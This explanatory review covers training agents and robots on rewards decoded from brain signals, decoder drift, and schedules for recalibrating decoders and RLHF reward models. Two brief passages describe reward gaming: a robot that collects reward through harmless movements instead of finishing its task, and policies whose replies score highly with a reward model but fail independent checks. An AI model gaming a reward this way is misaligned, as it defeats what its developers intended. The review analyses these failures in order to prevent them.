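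Rewards from a decoder that is right most of the time can still rank a wrong action above a right one if its error rate depends on the action. For example, a robot might correctly detour around an obstacle but surprise the person watching, so that the decoder reports a mistake 60% of the time. If the reward is 1 when the decoder reports no mistake and 0 when it does, the detour's average reward is 0.4. If the decoder also misses half of the cases in which the robot passes too close to the obstacle, that wrong action's average reward is 0.5, and more training reinforces the wrong choice. If these two actions make up a tenth of all moves and the decoder is 90% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is still above 85%.

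Decoders make some errors more often on particular actions. In the maze, Xu and colleagues' decoder detected 77% of the agent's moves to the wrong square but 72% of the times it wrongly stayed put. Nine of the ten mistakes it detected most reliably were wrong moves. An agent trained on these rewards alone would slightly prefer standing still to moving the wrong way, whether or not the people watching did.

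### Using the same decoder for several games

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a decoder trained on one game works on another. This matters because fitting a decoder requires examples of known mistakes, and nobody has those for a task the agent has yet to solve. Five people watched an agent play a maze game, a game of catching a falling egg, and Wobble, in which a cursor moves towards a target. The table shows the decoder's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong move as more likely to be a mistake than a randomly chosen right move. Guessing would score 0.5.

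| Game tested | Trained on the same game | Trained on another game |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.89 | 0.81 (Catch), 0.69 (Wobble) |
| Catch | 0.83 | 0.79 (Maze) |
| Wobble | 0.77 | 0.68 (Maze) |

The response therefore transfers fairly well between some games. *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks* likewise reports a common error signal in tasks that use sight and hearing.

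In their first training method, a person watched every move the agent made while learning the maze, about 2,070 moves on average. In the second, people watched only 20 games before training began, giving about 506 judgments. The researchers fitted a reward function to those judgments and then trained the agent on it, much as developers do with an ordinary reward model. They report that the agent learned 2.25 times as fast with this feedback.

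They also reduced the weight of the brain-based reward during training, so that it halved about every 55 games. The game's own reward for winning gradually took over, which limited the harm from wrong labels. This works only for tasks that have a reliable reward of their own.

### Training a robot arm on replayed recordings

Two studies from 2025 applied the method to a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm must pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. Both used public EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes, and replayed them while the simulated arm learned. Because nobody was watching the simulated arm, a recording carries information about its moves only if the simulation pairs the arm's mistakes with recordings of mistakes. The studies can show that a reward this noisy is enough to train a robot, but not that a live observer would supply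 it.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, July 2025) trained each person's decoder on data from the other 11 people and kept it fixed. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, though for some people it was barely better than chance. Late in training, the robot succeeded in 0% of attempts when the reward covered only success and collisions, 39% when the decoder's output was added, and 54% when a hand-designed reward for following a good path was added instead.

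Kim and colleagues call the last two results comparable, but the robot with brain feedback succeeded about a quarter less often. The robot earned more with some people's brain signals than with the hand-designed reward, and less with others'. Even weak decoders helped, as the formula for the gap would predict if their errors were mostly random.

The 0% success rate without brain feedback probably makes the brain signals look more necessary than they are. Training in July lasted 150,000 steps, but in a similar task in November, with 250,000 steps, the robot succeeded in 22% of attempts without brain feedback.

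The November study, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the feedback counted. The total reward at each step was

reward from the task + α(0.5 − p),

where α is the weight of the feedback.

| Weight, α | Successful attempts | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No brain feedback | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
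| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

The robot did best with a weight of 0.3, and at 0.5 it did worse than with no brain feedback. Success rates had standard deviations of about 40 percentage points, so the small differences between neighbouring weights may be due to chance. Collision counts varied even more.

The researchers' explanation is that a high weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the robot too cautious. But a high weight could have a similar effect even with a perfect decoder. At a weight of 0.5, a robot earns 0.25 for every step that certainly isn't a mistake, whether or not it gets closer to the goal. If the reward for finishing the task doesn't outweigh this, the robot can collect a high reward by making harmless movements instead of finishing.

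The best of the three weights tested in the July study was 0.7. Despite the apparent contradiction, this isn't directly comparable with the November result, because the two studies used different reward formulas and different lengths of training. Developers would have to find the right weight for each task, and perhaps again if the decoder became less accurate.

### Reading blood flow, and the problem of new people

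Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but blood flow responds with a delay of 5 to 7 seconds, so fNIRS is better at following a person's reaction to a stretch of behaviour than at identifying which action caused the reaction.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded brain signals from 25 people aged 19 to 27 as they watched or controlled an agent in three tasks: moving a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft and playing Flappy Bird. The decoder had to classify the agent's play as good or bad or, in a harder version, as good, bad or the worst possible. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the six combinations of task and role except in the first and last rows.

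| Data used for training | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The same person only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group that includes the person | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Other people only | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Other people, then 20% of the new person's data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

On new people, the decoder was no better than guessing. Adding a little of their own data helped, with a reported average relative improvement of 17% for two levels and 41% for three. The two-level gain is only about 0.06 in F1 score. Each task lasted 2 to 5 minutes, so calibrating on 20% of the data takes at most a minute of recording, but a score of 0.55 is still too close to guessing to be much use as a reward.

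The high scores for familiar people may also be inflated. The decoder used windows of 5 to 7 seconds that started only 1 or 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test data, the test was easier than one on a new recording would have been.

Santaniello and colleagues didn't train an agent on these signals. Their labels came from the agent's performance, so the study doesn't show whether the decoder would reflect the judgment of a person who disagreed about what good play looks like. Some participants also said watching the spacecraft and Flappy Bird was boring, which suggests that passive feedback, like button presses, can suffer from inattention.

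EEG decoders can do much better on some tasks. *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* reports balanced accuracies between 93% and 99.8% for eight people. The decoder detected 89% to 100% of mistakes and correctly classified 98% to 99.7% of correct actions, so people differed mainly in how many mistakes the decoder missed. In the main version of the task, participants had to respond with a movement when they noticed a mistake, which may have made the mistakes easier to detect.

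### Learning only from confident feedback

Brain-based rewards can also train the decoder in an ordinary BCI. In actor-critic learning, the actor is a decoder that chooses a movement, and the critic judges whether the movement was right. *A Symbiotic Brain-Machine Interface through Value-Based Decision Making* (Mahmoudi and Sanchez, 2011) proposed taking the critic's judgment from the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that responds to expected rewards. The user could then retrain the decoder without following any cues.

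A critic that is often wrong limits how good the actor can become. Prins, Sanchez and Prasad (2014), in *A confidence metric for using neurobiological feedback in actor-critic reinforcement learning*, added a confidence value, ρ, to the learning rule. In the original rule, the critic's feedback, r, is 1 for a right movement and −1 for a wrong one. The new rule replaces r with ρr, so feedback with zero confidence neither encourages nor discourages the chosen movement.

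As printed, the formula would still change the decoder slightly at zero confidence, because one of its terms contains 1 − ρr, but the researchers say their decoder didn't learn from such trials at all. They tested the method on simulated neurons and on recordings of a marmoset choosing between two actions. The table shows how often the actor chose correctly.

| Critic's accuracy | Simulated, without confidence | Simulated, with confidence | Marmoset, without confidence | Marmoset, with confidence |
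|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 87% | 92% | 77% | 83% |

In the first row, the critic was right half the time. That provides no information in a task with two choices, so the whole improvement came from the confidence values. The researchers had set these to 1 when the feedback was right and 0 when it was wrong, which no real system could do without already knowing the answers. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a confidence measure could achieve.

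*Feedback for reinforcement learning based brain-machine interfaces using confidence metrics* (2017) estimated confidence from the feedback signal itself. The decoder learned at full speed when confidence was above 0.2, more slowly in an ambiguous range below that, and not at all when confidence was low. This improved performance and stability, but the brain signals were again simulated.

Such a threshold works well if most errors come from scores near zero. Suppose a critic's score averages 1 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and positive scores count as right. The critic is correct 84% of the time. If it ignores scores between −1 and 1, it is correct on 96% of the rest. Now suppose drift adds 1 to every score. Wrong actions then average 0, and the critic counts half of them as right. Ignoring scores between −1 and 1 doesn't help, because half of the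 remaining wrong actions score above 1. As with ensembles of reward models, confidence based on old data doesn't reveal that the person has changed.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of wrong rewards by using the brain signal only as information. Their agent searches a grid for a hidden target and earns a fixed reward for reaching it. At each step it also receives the decoder's guess about whether the last move was a mistake, along with what it can see nearby. A network with memory combines these clues over several steps, so one wrong guess needn't mislead it. With a simulated signal that was right 70% of the time, the agent finished 14.1% faster than without one, and with real users it finished 14.9% faster. Decoder errors can slow this agent down without changing its goal. However, developers need another source of reward, which they lack when human judgment defines success.

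### How the response changes from one day to another

The best evidence on drift comes from Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG*. On two days about a month apart, 25 stroke patients tried to move a hand or foot 400 times. After each attempt, they saw a tick or a cross. They believed the symbol depended on their brain signals, but it was random. The table shows how often two decoders could tell from the EEG which symbol the patient had just seen.

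| Training data | Neural network | Simpler linear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same day | 90% | 69% |
| Same person, the other day | 63% | 68% |
| Other people | 61–66% | 67–72% |

With the neural network, the gap in average reward between right and wrong actions would shrink from 0.8 to 0.26 in a month. An agent would then need about 25 times as many rewards to tell them apart. The linear decoder's gap would barely shrink, but it was much smaller to begin with. The network had apparently learned patterns that held only on the day of training, so drift depends on the decoder as well as the person.

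Training a decoder on a person's own recordings from a month earlier also worked no better than training it on other people's. The decoders trained on other people had far more data, though, so this doesn't prove that people change as much in a month as they differ from one another. A person's accuracy on the first day didn't predict their accuracy on the second, so it would be a mistake to label someone a nonresponder after one session. Usama and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the response stable in healthy people, so strokes may have made it less reliable.

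*A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* also found a decline, in a smaller test of six people. Within a session, the best decoder identified 76.6% of errors and 89.3% of correct trials. When it was trained on one session and tested on another many days later, these figures fell to 66.2% and 74.1%. The gap between the share of errors it labelled as errors and the share of correct trials it mislabelled as errors fell from 0.66 to 0.40. The averages hide a more serious problem in two people, because the decoder leaned towards calling trials correct for one and towards calling them errors for the other. If the decoder gave every trial the same label, the reward would contain no information.

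Neither of these studies trained an agent. The studies that did train one on error-related potentials compared people, games or feedback weights, and none tested whether the reward still worked weeks later. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Provide Stable Brain-Machine Interface Control* dealt with changing neural signals only in the actor. According to Prins and colleagues, its critic compared each movement with the known right answer, so the reward couldn't drift.

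Another difficulty in a live system is that the agent's progress changes the data the decoder receives. For the critic whose scores average 1 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones, the overall average is 0 when half of the agent's actions are wrong. It rises to 0.8 when only 10% are wrong, although the person's brain hasn't changed. A system that corrected for this apparent baseline shift would subtract 0.8 from every score and then classify 42% of right actions as mistakes.

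Developers could avoid this by having the agent occasionally make deliberate mistakes as anchor items. If the decoder detected 90% of them last month and only 65% now, something has changed in the person or the recording. To help find out what changed, developers could ask the person whether these actions still look like mistakes. If they say yes, the brain signal has probably drifted and the decoder needs recalibrating. If they say no, their standards have changed, and the decoder may be detecting their new opinion correctly.

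## How often to recalibrate

Developers can retrain a decoder or reward model on a fixed schedule, update it continuously in small steps, or wait until monitoring detects a problem. Updating too often wastes the user's time or the evaluators' labels, but if developers wait too long, people are left with a model that no longer fits them.

### Schedules, alarms and small updates on the same data

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these rules on simulated data. A simple linear model predicted a yes-or-no label from ten numbers, 10,000 times in a row, and the relationship between the numbers and the label changed halfway through. Each rule was limited to 5, 10 or 20 full retrainings. One alarm went off when recent errors passed a threshold. Another, ADWIN, used a statistical test for a change in the error rate. The table shows accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between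 retrainings.

| When the model retrains | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detects a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best except when the rule kept switching back and forth. The alarms did better there, but their lead may be due to chance. The schedule also did best on real records of network attacks and loan defaults. On the simulated data, though, adjusting the model slightly after every example beat all of these methods, with an average accuracy of about 77%. Adding full retraining to these small updates made no practical difference.

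The threshold alarm wasted its retrainings by using them too early. When retraining was fast, it used an average of 11.7 before the change and none after it. The alarm's sensitivity explains much of this. It went off when the error rate over the last 200 predictions reached 27%, and the normal rate was about 24%. Chance alone typically moves the error rate in a sample of 200 by about 3 points, so a less sensitive alarm might have done better. ADWIN used only 30% of its retrainings, because gradual change never raised the error rate sharply enough to trigger the rest.

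Every method in this test also received the right answer after each prediction, at no cost. A BCI user provides something similar by confirming each decoded sentence, but a reward model needs a steady supply of paid labels from evaluators, both for small updates and for an alarm based on errors.

### Nearly two years of home use

The longest record of speech BCI use comes from T15, the man with ALS who spoke more than 183,000 sentences at home. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, by Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), covers nearly two years and more than 3,800 hours. Once his care partners could start the system without a researcher present, T15 used it on 364 of 397 days.

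T15 rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, but that includes sentences he had fixed himself. The decoder got 53.3% exactly right, he corrected another 12.9%, and he rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which for him meant that at least two thirds of the words were right. One sentence he rated mostly correct was "very decision because you will see so many jokes." Only T15 knew what he had meant to say, so the researchers couldn't check his ratings. When he copied sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right, but Card and colleagues say that accuracy in conversation wasn't consistently as high.

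The table shows how the system kept up with changes in his brain signals.

| Part of the system | When it changed | Source of labels | T15's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages used by the speech decoder | Continually, from the last 5–20 utterances | None needed | None |
| Speech decoder's weights | In the background, after the first 5–6 sentences of the day | Sentences he confirmed, plus prompted ones | A rating for each sentence, and up to 20 prompted sentences a day |
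| First cursor decoder | When he played a calibration game | Known targets | 16.9 minutes a day |
| Later cursor decoder | Averages only, during the same game | None needed for the averages | 9.2 minutes a day |

The speech decoder had a safeguard against bad updates. About two thirds of the new sentences went into training and the rest into a test set, and new weights replaced the old ones only if they did better on the test set. Each training batch also contained sentences from three earlier days. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers warned T15 that marking wrong sentences as correct could make the decoder worse. He usually fixed sentences that were nearly right and rejected those too wrong to fix, so the decoder probably learned little from its worst failures.

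On day 412, the researchers fixed a major bug in the background updates, and accuracy rose immediately. The updates evidently mattered, but the system had worked well enough to use every day even with the bug.

T15 recalibrated the cursor himself, each day and whenever he noticed his control getting worse. *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by Casey and Nick, explains that this was worth the trouble because Casey (T15) needed a mouse to work independently. He used the cursor for about two hours a day, so 17 minutes of calibration was a considerable amount of time. The later decoder, a neural network trained on up to 44 earlier sessions, nearly halved the calibration time, but the data on that decoder cover less than a month. His care partners also spent about 20 minutes a day setting up the equipment, which no change to the decoder would shorten.

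This record shows that frequent updates are practical at home, but not how frequent they need to be, because nobody tested how T15 would have done with fewer. His signals were also fairly stable. On three of his four electrode grids, the pattern of activity during speech stayed similar over 18 months.

### Giving the user time to learn

Users have little chance to become skilled with a cursor decoder that keeps changing. Daniel Silversmith, Karunesh Ganguly and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) studied this with a man paralysed in all four limbs, who controlled a cursor through electrodes on the surface of his brain. At first, the researchers reset the decoder every day, and the man sometimes needed hours to gain control and on some days gave up (Weiler, 2020, *First ‘Plug and Play’ Brain Prosthesis Demonstrated in Paralyzed Person*).

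The researchers then started each day with the previous day's weights and let the decoder keep adapting. His control improved over many days, until he could perform at his best as soon as he began. Learning went better when the decoder updated no faster than his brain could follow, about once every 10 seconds. Eventually the researchers turned the updates off, and his performance didn't decline over 44 days.

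The carried-over weights may not explain all of the improvement, because the participant had more practice by the time the daily resets stopped and surface electrodes record unusually steady signals. A later reset, after several weeks of continuous learning, gave better evidence that he had learned a skill. *Stable recordings enable ‘plug-and-play’ control of brain–computer interface* (Freeman, 2020) reports that he quickly returned to the same patterns of brain activity, which trained the decoder back to its earlier state. He also learned to click without losing control of the cursor.

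In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) also found that the brain's representation of a prosthetic device becomes stable and easy to recall. In UCSF Health's *First neuroprosthesis expands vocabulary and mobility for man with paralysis*, Ganguly says that a patient using a robotic arm could repeat a task a month after learning it without doing worse.

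Speech decoders may not need this stability. Around day 600, Card and colleagues replaced T15's speech decoder with a different kind of neural network and saw no temporary drop in accuracy, although they didn't test this formally. In the *Peer Review File*, they suggest this is because the decoded words appear after a short delay, so T15 doesn't adjust to them from moment to moment as he does to a cursor.

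### Whether evaluators need stable instructions

Evaluators don't rely on the reward model's scores when they label, so developers can replace the reward model without disrupting their work. But evaluators do have to learn the labelling guidelines. If the guidelines change with every batch, evaluators must keep relearning the task, and developers can't tell whether a shift in the labels comes from the evaluators or from the new wording. Meta kept its guidelines almost constant for this reason.

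However, keeping a guideline fixed is less clearly good than keeping a decoder fixed. A cursor user can learn many different mappings from brain activity to movement, and it hardly matters which one. But if a guideline is wrong, evaluators who have learned it well will give consistently wrong labels. Developers may then have good reason to revise it, as those in *Who Validates the Validators?* did.

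A sensible compromise is to change guidelines rarely and on known dates, and to have evaluators judge the same anchor items under the old and new versions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends keeping a versioned record of rubrics and prompts with the reward model. The case for stable guidelines is still only an inference from how people learn to control a cursor, a very different task from judging replies.

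### A simple rule for the interval

Suppose each recalibration costs c, and the daily loss from using an outdated model grows by k for each day since the last one. Over T days, the loss adds up to kT²/2. Adding the cost of one recalibration and dividing by T gives the average cost per day:

c/T + kT/2.

A longer interval lowers the cost of recalibrating but raises the loss from drift. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

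T = √(2c/k).

If c is 100 and k is 2, the best interval is √100, or 10 days, and the average cost is 10 + 10 = 20 a day. Recalibrating every 5 days or every 20 days costs 25 a day, only a quarter more. The numbers are invented and the formula is only an illustration, but they suggest that developers don't need to get the interval exactly right.

The square root also reduces the effect of uncertainty about k. If k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8, a sixteenfold range, the best interval is between 20 days and 5, only a fourfold range. If the two extremes are equally likely, developers should put the average k, 4.25, into the formula, which gives about 7 days. The midpoint of the two intervals, 12.5 days, is too long because waiting does so much harm if drift turns out to be fast.

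In practice, the uncertainty can be even greater. Suppose developers measure a reward model's accuracy on 1,000 fresh labels, then on another 1,000 ten weeks later, and it falls from 72% to 70%. The margin of error on the change is about 4 points, so the true change could be anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 6. If the loss is really 6 points, k is three times the estimate and the interval should be about 40% shorter, but if there is no loss, the model doesn't need recalibrating.

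Delays increase the loss but don't change the best interval in this formula. If a model is 5 days out of date when it goes into use, the loss is 5k higher every day, whatever the schedule. Delays also limit how short the interval can be. In Dasari's tests, one schedule had a retraining every 500 steps, but each took 520 steps to complete and deploy. The system couldn't start a new retraining until the last had finished, so it skipped every other one.

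Short projects may not need recalibration either. With c at 100 and k at 2, a single recalibration halfway through is worthwhile only if the project lasts more than about 14 days. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general limit that doesn't assume steady drift. In the terms used here, a model should be retrained at most N − √(c/k) times in a project of N days, where k is the most that training on one more day's data can change the daily loss. With the same numbers, this limit rules out retraining in projects of up to eight days.

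### Updating while the old model still works

Recalibration from inferred labels takes so little of the user's time that the formula favours short intervals. If c falls from 100 to 1, the best interval falls from 10 days to one. But the old model must still be good enough to infer the labels, and the formula leaves out this limit. CORP, the method of Fan and colleagues, needs decoded text that is still mostly right, and PRI-T also works best with small, frequent updates. If a decoder becomes too poor to supply labels after 20 days, developers have to update it before then, even if the formula gives 30 days.

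A user who has been away for several weeks may find that the decoder is already past this point and need another way to start a calibration with known targets. T15 could open the calibration game by looking at a button on the screen. Luo and colleagues suggest that a simple, stable decoder like theirs could start calibration sessions for a more capable one that drifts.

Recalibrating more often doesn't help a reward model that labels its own training data, because the new labels only repeat its old predictions. It does help if evaluators see the model's predictions and correct them. The longer developers wait between updates, the more predictions are wrong, and the more chances a careless evaluator has to accept a wrong one.

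### When an alarm beats a calendar

An alarm is most useful when changes are rare and sudden. Suppose a change happens about once in 200 days and costs 10 a day until someone recalibrates, which costs 100. On a fixed schedule, the change goes uncorrected for half an interval on average, so the daily cost is

100/T + 0.025T.

The best interval is then 63 days, with an average loss of about 3.2 a day. If an alarm takes 10 days to detect the change and also goes off by mistake once every 200 days, each 200-day period has two recalibrations and 10 bad days, for a total loss of 300, or 1.5 a day. The alarm is better than the fixed schedule as long as running it adds less than about 1.7 a day. With five false alarms per period instead of one, the loss rises to 3.5 a day and the fixed schedule is better.

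When Dasari tried the drift detector ADWIN on records of fraudulent payments, it used up all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. Regol and colleagues also found that methods that retrain whenever they detect drift retrain far too often when retraining is expensive. Their method forecasts how well the current model and a retrained one would perform, then weighs the difference against the cost of retraining. It did better than existing methods on seven datasets.

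Detecting when a decoder is getting worse can take almost no extra work. MINDFUL needs no labels, and T15 could feel when the cursor was getting worse. But a change in brain signals doesn't always mean that the decoder needs updating. T15's signals tended to be weaker when he was drowsy, and the speech decoder sometimes produced nonsense sentences while he appeared to be asleep. If an alarm triggered recalibration at those times, it could fit the decoder to a sleepy user.

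An alarm for evaluator drift in a reward model needs about 156 human judgments to detect a fall in agreement from 80% to 70%, so a team that collects 10 a day would wait about 16 days. Some sudden changes don't require an alarm because developers know when they happen. If a new team of evaluators starts on Monday, developers can plan to test the reward model on that team's first labels.

It probably makes sense to combine scheduled recalibration for gradual drift with an alarm for sudden, unplanned changes. Dasari proposed this combination but didn't test it.

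### What an evaluation team would have to measure

No study appears to have compared retraining schedules while measuring drift in real evaluators. The tests by Dasari and by Regol and colleagues had no evaluators whose preferences could drift, and the controlled experiments on regularly retraining reward models used judges that never changed. A team choosing a retraining interval therefore has to collect its own data.

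The cost of an update includes the labels, the training and the tests before release. To estimate how much accuracy it loses by not updating, the team can keep its old reward models and test each one on every later batch of labels, as Meta did. Regol and colleagues' method learns from this kind of test history and is designed to work with only 10 to 20 past datasets. The team should also train a new model and test it on the same batches, because newer replies may be harder for any model to tell apart, and retraining can't recover accuracy lost for that reason.

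Evaluators also need to judge some of the old pairs again, so that the team can separate evaluator drift from policy shift. For example, a reward model that predicted 72% of choices correctly when it was new might now predict 71% of evaluators' new choices on the old pairs, but only 64% of their choices on pairs from the current policy. Evaluator drift would then account for about 1 point of the 8-point drop in accuracy. The other 7 points would probably be due to policy shift, unless a newly trained model also did worse on the current pairs.

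The team then has to decide how much a point of accuracy is worth, to compare the loss in accuracy with the price of labels. Regol and colleagues count this among the main difficulties of deciding when to retrain. For a reward model, that value depends on how hard the team optimizes the policy against the model's scores.

### Why active training needs earlier updates

During reinforcement learning, a policy can change more in a day than its evaluators do in months. If evaluator drift alone raises the daily loss by 0.5 each day and a recalibration counts as a loss of 100, the formula gives an interval of 20 days. If policy shift raises the daily loss by another 7.5 each day, the interval falls to 5 days. More training against the old reward model does not remove the need to update it. Ackermann and colleagues point out that even unlimited reinforcement learning may not reach the best policy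 if the reward model stays fixed.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared schedules in this setting, using a large reward model in place of people. Collecting every label at the start and training once gave the worst results. Retraining from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons worked better. They say that retraining more often improves results further but takes too much compute.

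They therefore designed a continuous method that updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and combined it with a way of choosing the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this matched the result of training only once, on 200,000. But performance eventually collapsed unless they added a small constant bonus to the training signal. The judge never changed, so the gain came from updating the reward model as the policy changed and from choosing more informative pairs. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would follow evaluators whose judgments drift.

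Frequent updates can also be wasteful when the policy has hardly changed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes training a language model to predict its own responses, which change as the model trains. Refreshing the labels to match the new responses made training take 25–60% longer and didn't improve the results, because the responses had changed too little after about 250 steps.

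During active training, the number of days elapsed is a poor guide to when to update the reward model. Meta's September reward model had lost as much accuracy after 25 days as after three months, so its accuracy didn't fall steadily as the formula assumes. If most of the drop comes with the next version of the policy, it makes more sense to update the reward model with each new version, or after a set number of training steps.

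Developers can detect policy shift more easily than evaluator drift. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for replies that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks. These signs can prompt an update before the next scheduled one. They won't appear when only the evaluators have changed, so developers still need to collect fresh human judgments on a schedule.
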